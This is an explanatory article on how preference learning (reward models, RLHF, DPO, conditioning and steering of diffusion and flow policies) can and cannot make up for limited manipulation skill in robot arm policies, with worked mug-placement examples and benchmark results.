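# How far preference learning can make up for limited manipulation skill in robot policies

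## How robot policies are trained and how preferences reach them

Preference learning methods adjust how a robot does a task based on people's judgements of its behaviour. Most current work concerns a robot arm with a gripper, controlled by a neural network called the policy, which turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. Engineers train a base policy before anyone states a preference. Preference methods then change the base policy or its outputs.

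Suppose a robot has to put a mug on a shelf for a person who wants the handle to point outward, within easy reach. The goal is to get the mug onto the shelf. The direction of the handle is an execution preference, a wish about how the robot does the task that doesn't change the goal. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task, and it can reach the goal but violate the preference, for example by leaving the handle against the wall.

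### Learning from demonstrations

Base policies usually come from imitation learning. A person drives the arm by remote control (teleoperation) and places the mug many times, while a computer records the images, joint positions and commands. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu et al., 2023) describes the simplest version, also called behaviour cloning, as supervised regression. The network receives an observation, and training adjusts its weights until its output is close to what the person did at that moment. Training uses no reward. If half of the demonstrators left the handle facing the wall, the network learns to reproduce that placement too.

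A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a base policy made by further training a vision-language model, a network that has already learned to interpret images and text from web data, to output robot actions. *Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts VLAs into single-system and dual-system models. In a single-system model, one network interprets the scene and generates the movement. For example, the open-source OpenVLA divides each of seven action dimensions into 256 bins and predicts a bin for each dimension in turn, much as a language model predicts words. A dual-system model keeps the vision-language model as a backbone that interprets the scene and adds a second network, the action expert, that generates the movement.

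*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), from the company Physical Intelligence, is an influential model of the dual kind. It adds an action expert with 300 million parameters to a vision-language model with 3 billion. It takes two or three camera images, a language command and the joint angles as input, and outputs a sequence of 50 future actions, at control rates of up to 50 per second. The model was trained first on over 10,000 hours of robot data of mixed quality, then on between 5 and 100 or more hours of carefully chosen demonstrations for each task. Black, Brown and colleagues kept the mixed data because clean demonstrations contain few mistakes, so a policy trained only on them has no examples of how to recover from one.

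In the mug example, the backbone has to connect the words "handle outward" with a curved bit of ceramic in the image, and the action expert has to turn the wrist by the right amount and let go without tipping the mug over. The division between the two is unclear in practice because the backbone passes internal features to the action expert rather than a readable message. In hierarchical models, the other large family in the survey by Shao and colleagues, a planner outputs readable subtasks, keypoints or a proposed path, and a separate policy carries them out. An engineer can then check whether the plan had the handle pointing the right way before examining the arm's movements.

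### One scene, several motions

Plain regression works poorly when people demonstrate the same task in different ways. Suppose half of the demonstrators turned the wrist by 180 degrees before setting the mug down, so that the handle faced outward, and the other half did not turn it. A network that outputs a single angle and minimises squared error does best by predicting 90 degrees, which leaves the handle pointing along the shelf, a position that nobody demonstrated. *Hyper-DP3* (2026) lists this mode averaging among the standard weaknesses of behaviour cloning.

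Diffusion policies avoid averaging the demonstrated actions by sampling. Chi and colleagues corrupt recorded action sequences with random noise and train a network to estimate the noise. To act, the robot starts from pure noise, removes some of the noise the network estimates, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats until a clean sequence remains. It executes the first part of that sequence and plans again from a new image. Roboticists call such a short sequence an action chunk. In Chi and colleagues' example, an arm can go round a block on the left or the right to push it. Their policy learned both ways and commits to one in each rollout.

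Most recent VLAs with an action expert use a close relative, flow matching, for which *ScaleVLA* (2026) gives a compact recipe. Take a demonstrated chunk A and random noise ε, and mix them at a "flow time" τ between 0 and 1:

A_τ = (1 − τ)·ε + τ·A

As τ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from the noise ε to the demonstration A, with velocity A − ε. The network receives the mixture, the time τ and the scene, and training minimises the squared difference between its output and A − ε. At run time, the robot draws fresh noise and follows the predicted velocity for four steps in *ScaleVLA* and ten in π0.

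In a simplified example, the chunk is one number, +1 for the half turn of the wrist and −1 for no turn. With ε = 0.2 and A = 1, the target velocity is 0.8, and four steps of a quarter each take the number from 0.2 through 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 to 1. But training also pairs ε = 0.2 with demonstrations where A = −1, so the network cannot match every target. It learns an average velocity at each point, and that average depends on where the point lies. With the demonstrations split evenly, an ideally trained network carries starting values above zero to +1 and starting values below zero to −1. Half of the random draws fall on each side, so the robot turns the wrist in about half of its attempts, even when the mug, its position and the instruction stay the same. Once the scene and the step rule are fixed, the initial noise alone determines the chunk, as *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable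 Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026) points out.

Researchers disagree about whether such policies perform tasks well because they can represent multiple modes, meaning distinct ways of doing the same task. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) rejects that explanation and credits the step-by-step computation, with supervision at the intermediate steps and some randomness in training. Variety still matters for preference learning, because a method that picks among motions needs a policy that actually produces more than one.

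### From a comparison to a reward

People often find it hard to put a number on a rollout and easy to say which of two they like better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, turned such answers into a training signal for deep networks. A second network, the reward model, takes a recording of a rollout and returns a score r. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, links the scores to the person's choice between rollouts a and b:

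P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts who wins.

Suppose rollout a leaves the handle facing outward, rollout b leaves it against the wall, and the half-trained reward model scores them 1.5 and 0.3. The gap is 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77, so the model predicts a 77% chance that the person picks rollout a. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, which is 0.26 if the person picks rollout a and 1.46 if they pick rollout b. Training then adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. The size of the gradient with respect to the gap equals the probability the model gave to the rejected rollout. Picking rollout a therefore widens the gap with a gradient of size 0.23, while picking rollout b narrows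 it with a gradient of size 0.77. After many comparisons, rollouts with features that people keep choosing, such as a visible handle, end up with high scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

People's answers don't always fit the formula, so Christiano and colleagues also let them call two clips equally good or impossible to compare. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and pairs that can't be compared are discarded. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. In the mug example, this lowers the prediction from 77% to 74%. It also caps every prediction at 95%, so one careless answer cannot produce a very large loss.

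Their clips lasted one to two seconds, which is too short to judge the mug task if the clip ends while the arm is still on its way to the shelf. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) instead show people two whole rollouts. They also don't ask which is better overall, because one rollout may be faster while the other is more careful. Annotators name their own criteria, such as "speed" or "handle direction", and compare the rollouts on each. A single reward model then takes a recording and the name of a criterion, and returns a score for that criterion alone.

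In either form, the reward model assigns a number to a recording. It encodes the preference about the handle but doesn't specify how to move the wrist.

### Four routes from preferences to behaviour

Reinforcement learning on the fitted reward is the original route. Christiano and colleagues ran three processes side by side: the policy acted in simulation and a learning algorithm raised its predicted reward, people compared clips of what it had done, and the reward model refitted itself to their answers. Later work on language models added a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy, with a coefficient β that sets its strength. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write down the policy that best balances reward against penalty:

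new probability of a ∝ (old probability of a) · exp(r(a)/β)

If a robot turns the wrist in half of its attempts and the scores are 1.5 and 0.3, as above, β = 1 gives the handle-outward placement a probability of 77%. A weaker penalty of β = 0.5 gives it 92%. A motion whose old probability was zero stays at zero, whatever its score.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that language-model work made standard, is hard to use on real arms for two reasons. It needs fresh rollouts for every update, and Torne and colleagues judge that it uses too many to be practical on hardware. PPO also compares an action's probability under the new and old policies, but a diffusion policy does not provide an explicit probability for the action it outputs, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026) notes. *PrT-Flow* (2026) describes several ways to address the missing probability.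 DPPO treats each denoising step as a small decision with its own probability. FPO builds a substitute for this probability from the flow-matching loss. PrT-Flow itself uses a generator that gives the probability of the final action directly.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula above for the reward, which gives r(a) = β·log(new probability/old probability) plus a term that is the same for every action in a given scene. Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula and the shared term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy's own weights:

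loss = −log σ( β·log[π(a)/π_ref(a)] − β·log[π(b)/π_ref(b)] )

Here a is the preferred rollout, b is the rejected one, π is the policy in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting policy. At first π equals π_ref, so both logarithms are zero and the implied probability of the person's choice is one half. Each update makes a more likely and b less likely, and changes the policy most for pairs it still ranks wrongly. At β = 0.5, a reward gap of 1.2 corresponds to multiplying the odds of the outward placement by e^2.4, or about 11. Starting from even odds, this raises the probability of the outward placement to 92%, which matches the policy that reinforcement learning would aim for.

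For a VLA that outputs bins, π(a) is easy to compute because the log-probabilities of the bins add up. Flow-matching VLAs have no such sum. *CrossVLA* (Liu, 2026) substitutes the negative flow-matching error, so a chunk counts as likely if the network predicts its velocity well. *DEFLECT* (2026) uses a similar substitute and describes it as a score motivated by a bound on the likelihood, not the exact log-probability. DPO on a flow-matching policy therefore relies on an approximation that the original derivation did not need.

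Reinforcement learning and DPO store the preference about the handle in the policy's weights, along with everything else that produces the motion, so a user who later wants the handle to the left has to train the policy again. Conditioning avoids this by making the preference an input. Torne and colleagues score every recorded rollout with their reward model, then train the policy by imitation to reproduce the rollout's actions given the scene and the scores, such as high on handle direction and average on speed. At run time, the user requests a high score for handle direction. They put the scores for each criterion on a common scale because the policy would have no relevant examples for a request far outside the range in the data. *PrefPI* (2026) starts from classifier-free guidance, which amplifies the effect of such a condition during sampling. The simplest kind of conditioning adds "with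 the handle outward" to the instruction, but whether this changes the motion depends on whether the training labels distinguished between handle directions.

The fourth route leaves the base policy frozen and steers it while it samples. Steering means changing which behaviour a policy produces without collecting new demonstrations of the desired behaviour. *PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gets its comparisons from an operator who takes over when the robot goes wrong. For each moment of the takeover, it pairs the ten actions the person took with ten that the frozen policy would have generated from the same state, and labels the person's as preferred. The operator never has to answer a question, and the data are richer than ordinary comparisons because they contain a corrected motion as well as a preference.

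A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these pairs yields a score F for any chunk in any scene. During flow sampling, Tang and colleagues add one term to the velocity v at each step:

next sample = current sample + step size · (v + λ · gradient of F)

The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the chunk raises its score most. Tang and colleagues compute it at an estimate of where the current sample will end up, because F was trained only on finished chunks. λ sets the strength of the push, and at λ = 0 the base policy runs as before. In the one-number version of the mug, a sample at −0.1 halfway through would drift to −1 and leave the handle against the wall. If the guidance pushes it above zero, the base policy's own velocity carries it to +1. The score network supplies the preference, while the frozen action expert still supplies most of the motion. Too strong a push can move the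 chunk away from anything a demonstrator did, so Tang and colleagues penalise large gradients in training and suppress the guidance near ordinary expert actions.

The initial noise determines a flow-matching chunk, so the policy can also be steered before sampling begins. *Steering Generative Reinforcement Learning into Stable Robotic Controller* (2026) treats a diffusion or flow policy as one function that maps noise and scene to action, so the noise can be chosen at run time. The robot can draw several noise samples, score the resulting chunks and execute the best one. Another method, DSRL, trains a small second policy that outputs only the starting noise. In the mug example, this second policy would learn to output noise above zero.

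## Knowing what is wanted and being able to do it

A robot that leaves a mug's handle against the wall may have stored the wrong preference, or it may have stored the right one but be unable to act on it. Placing the mug the way the person wants takes three steps, and all of them have to succeed.

Preference inference uses comparisons, language, corrections or past behaviour to work out what a person wants. It is correct if it ranks possible placements as the person would. Suppose that whenever the person chose a placement with the mug's handle pointing outward, the mug also stood near the edge of the shelf. The reward model may then learn to reward closeness to the edge. If it does, the arm will skilfully set the mug upright near the edge, with the handle pointing anywhere, and will repeat the error next time. An engineer can find this error without moving the arm, by checking which recorded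 placements the reward model scores highly.

In an elicitation failure, the policy has the skill, but the command, condition or guidance it receives doesn't bring it out. For example, the system may correctly conclude that the handle should face outward and add those words to the instruction. If the training labels never mentioned handles, the words change nothing. The placements are clean, but the handle faces outward only about half the time, with or without the added words. Those outward placements show that the policy can make the motion.

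Low-level skill is the ability to carry out a specified motion or contact reliably and within the task's tolerance. A policy that lacks only this skill may turn the wrist the right way but stop 30 degrees short, or tip the mug over as the fingers open. Its failures vary from one try to the next, but each looks like an attempt at the intended action.

The links multiply:

P(done as wanted) = P(inferred) · P(brought out, if inferred) · P(carried out, if brought out)

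With made-up values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the robot does what the person wants in about 41% of attempts. Perfect inference would raise that to 45%. Raising the last factor to 0.9 would give 73%. (The formula leaves out luck. A policy that turns the wrist in half of its attempts anyway will sometimes please a person whose wish it never received.)

Elicitation and skill are the hardest pair to tell apart by observing a policy's behavior. If a policy never turns the robot's wrist under any command tried, it may be unable to make the motion, or nobody may have found the command that produces it.

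### When no controller could do it

Hardware limits are easily mistaken for a lack of skill. If the wrist joint hits its stop 40 degrees before the handle faces outward, or the fingers are too thick to fit between the handle and the next cup, no controller can place the cup correctly, however many demonstrations or preference comparisons it is trained on.

Real grippers limit which tasks a robot can do. In *ContactBench 1.0*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted everyday contact tasks into eight skills and judged that a single arm with a parallel-jaw gripper, which has two fingers that close on each other, can complete six of them. Picking up several screws in one grasp is hard because the gripper has to hold the first screws while it closes on the next. Turning a key around in the hand is also hard because the gripper can do little more than let the key slide, often by pushing it against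 something.

One way to test whether a robot's hardware limits a policy is to have a person operate the same robot. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) did this for 18 real tasks on three models of two-armed robot. Expert operators, each with over 1,500 hours of practice, completed every task on every robot. In the results that the benchmark's maintainers froze on 3 July 2026, the best of ten policies, π0.5 (the successor to π0), succeeded in 12.8% of its 180 trials. The policies' failures were therefore not due to the arms and grippers. The comparison is weaker evidence about the cameras if the operators could see more than the policies.

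A person's failure at a task is much weaker evidence about what is possible than a success. In the simulated half of RoboDojo, experts using a virtual-reality interface managed only 64% on the tasks that test precision. The interface or the time limit may have caused the failures, so we can't conclude from them that the motions are impossible.

The hardware also includes sensors. Some of Xiang and colleagues' robots had touch sensors on the inner surface of the fingertips, but the backs of the fingers kept hitting the workpiece. Those sensors do not detect such collisions, so a policy that relies on them for touch cannot react.

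### Right intention, failed execution

The clearest early claim that a robot can have the preference right and still fail comes from Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *VLAS*. VLAS is a VLA that takes spoken commands. A separate module recognises the speaker's voice, looks up stored notes about that person, and passes them to the model as text. The system therefore retrieves preferences from a database and does not have to infer them from behaviour, which takes most of the difficulty out of the first link. In the simulated preference tasks, the same command should lead to different actions for different users. (That is broader than an execution preference, since the right object can change too.)

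VLAS succeeded in 84.6% of these tasks with the personal notes and 12.8% without them. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the failures occurred in the preference tasks and in the second stage of two-stage tasks. The errors followed a consistent pattern, whereas a VLA without personal notes failed in many different ways. The researchers took this consistency to suggest that the model "understands the instructions but fails to execute the actions successfully".

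On its own, this is weak evidence. Zhao and colleagues give no counts of labelled failures, and a model that always linked a preference to the wrong object would also fail consistently. A comparison in the same experiments is more persuasive. An ordinary VLA given the exact text of each command and the same stored notes scored 84.6%, the same as VLAS, so misheard commands probably don't explain the remaining failures. (VLAS did fall to 70% with recorded human voices instead of synthetic ones.) When both models were trained without data from the test scene, VLAS fell to 61.5% and the ordinary VLA with notes to 71.8%. The notes about a speaker don't depend on the scene, which suggests that much of the extra failure occurred after retrieval. These results don't show whether the robot was unable to make the motion or could make it but wasn't prompted to by the notes.

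*Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (Guo, Mo and colleagues, 2026) more directly addresses the gap between planning a movement and carrying it out. Its system, RoboDawn, uses a general vision-language model with no robot training. The model observes the scene and outputs commands such as "move 5 cm along this axis", "rotate" or "close the gripper". A motion planner carries them out, and the model observes the scene again. With GPT-6 Astra and one worked example per task, RoboDawn completed 47.2% of the simulated RoboDojo tasks, against 19.3% for the best robot-trained policy in the paper's comparison.

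Guo and colleagues describe three typical failures from those simulations. In the first, the model's high-level plan is right, but the motion misses at the end, for example when an object has to go into a small target region. In the second, a sensible sequence of commands produces a motion that hits nearby objects. In the third, the model stops pouring before enough liquid is in the cup. This failure differs from the other two because the arm did what the model commanded, but the model misjudged when the task was complete.

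At every round the model outputs its current plan and its estimate of progress along with the commands, so a person can judge its intention by comparing the plan with the motion. However, the written plan may not be what produced the commands. When Guo and colleagues removed the reasoning step in a test on another simulated benchmark, success fell from 47.0% to 34.8%, which suggests some connection. The failure analysis gives representative cases without counts, so it shows that the model can have the correct intention and still fail at positioning, but not how often this happens.

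The real-robot results fit the same account. Using Gemini 3.8 Flash and no worked examples, RoboDawn put a block in a basket in 9 of 10 trials, stacked blocks in 5 of 10 and folded cloth in 0 of 10, though none of these instructions is hard to interpret. Guo and colleagues attribute the lower success rate in stacking to the more exact perception and alignment it needs, and suspect that cloth folding fails because it involves so much gripper rotation. Several folds came close but were not neat enough to count. With ten trials per task, the gap between 9 and 5 could be partly due to chance, and the cloth task ran on a different robot.

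It is better to decide in advance what counts as the right intention. *Inference-time Policy Steering via Vision and Touch* (2026) describes a peg-insertion test with holes at the corners of a fixture and about 1 mm of clearance. The command names the top-left hole in ten trials and the top-right hole in another ten. The experimenters record whether the arm moves to the commanded side and, separately, whether the peg ends up in any hole. If the arm moves left as commanded and the peg then jams, they can see that the arm followed the command without having to interpret a written plan.

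### What low-level skill consists of

Manipulation skill includes at least four abilities: placing objects precisely, controlling contact and force, acting at the right moment, and recovering when something slips. A policy can be good at one and poor at another.

Xiang and colleagues tested manipulation skill without involving preferences or instructions. They trained each policy on a single task with 100 demonstrations, then ran 30 rollouts on a real arm. Because each policy had only one possible goal, its failures were failures of execution. The table gives their results for the two policies that relied on a wrist camera. Completion times cover only successful rollouts. A force of 40 newtons is roughly the weight of 4 kg.

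| Task | Diffusion Policy, successes | π0.5, successes | π0.5, rollouts with force above 40 N | π0.5, time relative to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thread a nut onto a screw | 8/30 | 14/30 | 27% | 1.22× |
| Tighten a screw with an Allen key | 0/30 | 17/30 | 7% | 1.50× |
| Plug in a charger | 2/30 | 6/30 | 40% | 0.89× |
| Turn a doorknob and open the door | 30/30 | 30/30 | 7% | 0.87× |
| Take one utensil from a full bin | 0/30 | 16/30 | 47% | 2.05× |
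| Pick up a thin card | 14/30 | 2/30 | 60% | 0.93× |

Broad pretraining usually helped, but not always. On the card, π0.5 did far worse than the much smaller Diffusion Policy.

**Positional precision.** Misalignment caused most of the failures with the nut and the charger. Whether a policy is precise enough depends heavily on the tolerance. *PACE* (2026) reports peg-insertion results at different clearances on ManipulationNet, a benchmark with standardised parts. A camera-only policy called ACT succeeded in 30% of attempts at 3 mm of clearance and in none at 0.1 mm. PACE, which adds touch, succeeded in 98% at 3 mm and 80% at 0.1 mm. *InsertAnything* (2026) reports 20 successes out of 20 on ManipulationNet, across five shapes and four tolerance levels, for a policy that uses force feedback. That policy only does the insertion, after a conventional motion planner has grasped the part and brought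 it to the hole.

In 2026, specialised systems can be very precise, but general-purpose policies are not. In July, the best of 30 policies succeeded in 12% of attempts at RoboDojo's simulated precision tasks, which include sliding tubes into narrow holes. Chen and colleagues say this is because the policies have limited control of contact and correct poorly once the arm has left its expected path.

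When plugging in the charger, the camera-only policies kept pushing after the pins had missed the holes. Adding touch sensors mostly didn't help in Xiang and colleagues' tests. A touch-equipped policy related to π0.5 threaded the nut as often as π0.5 did, 14 times in 30, but applied more than 40 newtons of force in 83% of rollouts. The people who gave the demonstrations had felt around for the outlet's holes, but the policies trained with touch signals didn't learn to search for them.

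The results from *PACE* suggest that how a policy uses touch matters more than whether it has touch sensing. In Xiang and colleagues' tests on a two-pin plug, *PACE* succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts, while Reactive Diffusion Policy (RDP), which also uses touch, succeeded in 19. *PaCo-VLA* (2026) takes another approach and makes the arm yield under load. The VLA proposes a target and a degree of compliance, meaning how far the arm gives way when pushed, and a safety layer filters those proposals. On a real connector, it made contact in 30 of 30 trials and completed the insertion in 27. A baseline whose safety layer lacked the semantic part made contact in 16 and completed 11. Both sets of results come from developers testing their own methods, so the margins may be smaller elsewhere.

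*VioLA* (Albaba, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2026) presents a humanoid policy that chooses body and hand motions, which separate pretrained controllers then carry out. It completed 31 of 35 manipulation trials. In the failed trials, the robot knocked over a shampoo bottle while reaching for it, or grasped a coat and dropped it. An additional task, carrying a bottle, failed in all five trials, partly because the robot mistimed closing its hand and starting to walk. Each prediction took about 160 milliseconds, and the robot receives 50 commands a second, so about eight control steps passed before a new plan arrived.

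Even with good controllers, some models manipulated objects poorly. Albaba and colleagues tested three pretrained models on top of the same controllers, and the models scored 31, 16 and 9 out of 35 on manipulation. The researchers attribute the difference to the models' choices of when and how to reach, grasp and release. Part of what looks like hand skill therefore depends on the policy that selects the motion.

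RoboDawn is far slower. In a timing test with another language model, it took 9.7 seconds, including network delay, to compute about 2 seconds of motion. By comparison, a mug that slips from the gripper a metre above the floor lands in less than half a second.

**Recovery from slips.** The Allen key often shifts in the gripper while it turns the screw. The camera-only policies didn't adjust their grip or aim when this happened. The policies with touch sensing often stopped as soon as the key slipped, as if the screw were tight. A policy related to π0.5 tightened 17 of 30 screws without touch sensing and 3 of 30 with it.

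Policies recover from mistakes better when they have time to try again. When Guo and colleagues raised RoboDawn's limit from 60 to 240 commands per attempt, its success rate with one worked example rose from 31.2% to 47.2%. They credit its memory of earlier steps and its ability to correct failures, which help when a block ends up in the wrong place but not when a mug is already falling.

### Two cases that strain the definitions

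If a person wants the mug on the shelf within five seconds, completion time reflects both how well the policy follows that preference and how skilled it is. A slow rollout could mean that the system never registered the wish for speed, that the policy did not follow the command, that the arm can't go faster without dropping the mug, or that the motors have reached their limit. In Xiang and colleagues' utensil task, π0.5 took twice as long as a person because it kept trying to grasp chopsticks without making proper contact, but completion time alone cannot distinguish those failed grasps from caution.

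Zhao and colleagues have figures on what a faster pace can cost. VLAS predicts several actions at once, and the robot carries them all out before it looks again. With five actions per prediction, it performed 2.5 actions a second and completed 3.70 of 5 chained subtasks on average. With 20, it performed 3.8 actions a second and completed 0.70. The instructions were the same in both conditions. (Going slower was no remedy: with one action per prediction, it completed 2.02.)

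The definitions still apply if the specified motion includes its pace. An evaluator can then test inference and elicitation by checking whether the arm speeds up at all when someone asks for speed, and test skill by checking whether it still sets the mug down upright at a five-second pace. The division isn't perfect, since a policy trained only on slow demonstrations may ignore the request because it can't produce a fast motion.

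Other preferences make the task itself harder. A person may want the robot to hold the mug by its handle, which is a smaller target than the body and lets the mug swing, so the robot needs a different motion to reach the same goal. Xiang and colleagues' door experiment shows how much a modest change can matter, although it didn't involve preferences. All four policies they tested opened the training door almost every time by turning the knob 60 degrees. On a door that looked identical but needed 72 degrees, three of them kept turning the knob by about the same amount and their success fell by half. At 80 degrees, it was close to zero. The fourth policy, RDP, turned the knob further and opened the 72-degree door in 80% of its rollouts and the 80-degree door in 53%. When the experimenters fitted a knob 5 mm narrower, all four policies closed their fingers to the old width and failed every time.

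A policy's skill therefore depends on the motion it has to perform. A policy that always succeeds at putting mugs on shelves may still fail when it has to hold them by the handle, so the fair baseline for a preference is how well the policy performs the motion that the preference requires.

A robot can also infer a preference correctly but not act on it because the action is too difficult. If a system scores its options and predicts that turning the wrist will often tip the mug, it may choose the safe placement, with the handle against the wall. The result is clean, repeatable and wrong, just as it would be if the system had inferred the wrong preference. One way to distinguish the two cases is to remove the risk, for example by using a mug with a heavy base, and see whether the robot now turns the handle outward.

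## Choosing among behaviours the policy already produces

Suppose a robot's reward model ranks every placement of the mug exactly as the person would. According to a simple argument, even this reward model can only change how often the robot produces each of its existing motions. If the argument is right, preference learning can't add a motion that the policy lacks.

### The reweighting argument

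The argument has three premises.

1. In a given scene, with a given instruction, the base policy produces each possible trajectory τ with a fixed probability π0(τ).
2. The person's preference enters training only as a score r(τ) for each trajectory. The score contains nothing about how to produce the motion.
3. Training looks for the policy π with the highest average score, minus a penalty for drifting away from the base policy.

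Written out, training maximises

E_π[r(τ)] − β·KL(π‖π0), with KL(π‖π0) = E_π[log(π(τ)/π0(τ))]

Here E_π is the average over the trajectories that π produces, and β is the strength of the penalty, as in the DPO formulas. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Moving the score inside the logarithm turns the whole expression into

−β·E_π[ log( π(τ) / (π0(τ)·exp(r(τ)/β)) ) ]

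Let Z be the sum of π0(τ)·exp(r(τ)/β) over all trajectories. Dividing by Z makes the bottom of the fraction a proper probability distribution, π*, and the expression becomes β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*). Only the KL term depends on π, and it is smallest when π equals π*. The best policy therefore follows the same formula that DPO starts from:

π*(τ) ∝ π0(τ)·exp(r(τ)/β)

A trajectory with π0(τ) = 0 keeps zero probability for any finite score, because a policy that gave it positive probability would incur an infinite penalty.

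The algebra is sound, but one objection to applying it to real policies is that they rarely give a motion a probability of exactly zero. A diffusion policy starts from random noise that can take any value, so almost every motion has some tiny probability, and in theory a high enough score can make it likely. Raising a trajectory's probability from 0.001 to one half means multiplying its odds by 999, which takes a score 6.9β above the rest. But a trajectory usually has to appear during training before training can make it more likely, and its score is reliable only if the reward model's training data included something similar. In practice, the limit is therefore the policy's effective support, the set of trajectories it produces with more than a negligible probability.

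The premise that preferences arrive only as scores is also false for some methods. When an operator takes over the arm, as in PreferenceFlow, the feedback includes a demonstration of the better motion. π0 need not stay fixed either, and *PrefPI*, which works with repeated feedback, is the main challenge to the argument's assumption that it does.

Preference training can still raise task success by reweighting behaviours the policy already produces. If half of a robot's attempts tip a mug over, shifting probability towards the other half makes the robot succeed more often without any new motion.

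### How often the wanted motion turns up

The simplest way to apply a preference is to draw several samples and execute the best. If each sample has an independent probability p of showing the wanted behaviour, the chance that at least one of N samples shows it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each sample independently has a probability p = 0.05 of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 50 samples succeeds is about 92%. With p = 0.001 it is about 5%, and the robot would need roughly 2,560 samples to reach 92%. A perfect reward model doesn't change these numbers, because it can only pick from the samples the policy has drawn.

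*RoboMonkey* (2025) measures how much the best action improves as more are sampled. It compares actions sampled from several VLAs with the recorded action in a public dataset and assumes an oracle that always picks the closest. The error of the chosen action falls steadily with more samples, often following an exponentiated power law. However, much of this improvement depends on the oracle. Even among more than 100 actions drawn uniformly at random, it found one closer to the recorded action than OpenVLA's single top prediction. A robot has no such oracle, so the curve shows what selection could achieve with a perfect scorer.

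The probability p also depends on the instruction, so a motion that looks absent under one command can be fairly common under another. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026) reports lower action error from sampling under several rewordings of an instruction than from sampling repeatedly under a single wording. If a different wording raised the probability of the handle-outward placement from 0.001 to 0.05, it would help as much as about 2,500 extra samples.

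Results also depend on whether the robot samples whole rollouts or shorter pieces. Most systems choose among short action chunks, several times per rollout. Suppose the wanted motion takes three unusual chunks in a row, each with probability 0.05. The full sequence has a probability of about 1 in 8,000, so 50 complete rollouts would contain it less than 1% of the time. A robot that draws 50 chunks at each of the three decisions has about a 79% chance of completing the sequence, provided its scorer recognises a good first step. Choosing in stages can therefore assemble a rollout that the base policy would almost never produce. This is consistent with the reweighting argument, because the base policy could already produce each chunk.

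### Errors that arise after the choice

The sampling formula treats a sample as good if the planned motion is good, but the arm may not follow the plan. As an illustration, suppose a peg has to arrive within 1 mm of the centre of a hole, measured along one direction. The robot chooses a plan that aims exactly at the centre. Slack in the joints and slip in the gripper then add a random error that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 mm. The chance that the error stays within 1 mm either way is

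2·Φ(1/3) − 1 ≈ 0.26

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Perfect selection therefore succeeds about 26% of the time. N does not appear in the formula, so drawing 5,000 samples instead of 50 changes nothing. If the error has the same spread in both directions across the hole, success falls to about 5%. Reaching 90% in the one-direction case would require a standard deviation of about 0.6 mm. (A robot that looks again during the approach can do better, because it makes a fresh choice after some of the error has occurred.)

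Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, measured such a gap between plan and motion in simulation. Over 102 chunks, the commands from a π0 policy added up to a median path of 315 mm per chunk, but the arm moved a median of only 98 mm because its controller carried out a fraction of each command. Scaling the prediction separately for each axis cut the median error at the end of the chunk to 19 mm. The robot executes only the first 10 of 50 steps before replanning, so the error over the part it executes is probably smaller. Predictions of this quality can help keep a bowl away from other dishes but are too coarse to identify the one sample that will land within a millimetre of its target.

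### Following the user or staying valid

An early experiment on steering frozen policies shows what happens when the user's wish pulls the motion away from what the policy usually does. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions*, posted their results in 2024 and presented them at the robotics conference ICRA in 2025. A user clicks on an object, sketches a path or pushes the arm, and the system turns this input into a distance that the motion should minimise. They compared six ways of sampling:

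- Random sampling runs the policy unchanged, as a baseline.
- Output perturbation overwrites the start of the motion with the user's correction and lets the policy continue from there.
- Post-hoc ranking draws a batch and executes the motion closest to the input.
- Biased initialisation starts denoising from a noisy copy of the user's input.
- Guided diffusion adds a gradient towards the input at every denoising step.
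- Stochastic sampling adds the same kind of gradient but repeats the update several times at each noise level.

Wang and colleagues score alignment (whether the robot did what the user indicated) separately from constraint satisfaction (whether the motion avoided collisions and completed a valid skill). A robot that picks up the wrong bowl without colliding with anything satisfies the constraints but is misaligned.

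Researchers trained a diffusion policy in a toy kitchen on 60 demonstrations of putting a bowl in a microwave and 60 of putting it in a sink. While the real arm was carrying out a randomly sampled skill, users tried to switch it to the other one. The last column of the table below is calculated from the other columns.

| Method | Aligned | Constraints satisfied | Both | Success among aligned attempts |
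|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 38% | 90% | 34% | 89% |
| Guided diffusion | 37% | 82% | 32% | 86% |
| Stochastic sampling | 71% | 73% | 55% | 77% |
| Output perturbation | 89% | 37% | 30% | 34% |

Physically pushing the arm gave the highest alignment, but about two thirds of those aligned attempts failed. The push had moved the arm to positions from which the policy often couldn't finish the task. Stochastic sampling was the best compromise between alignment and task completion. With both methods, aligned attempts failed more often than those of the unsteered policy, which a single success rate would not have shown.

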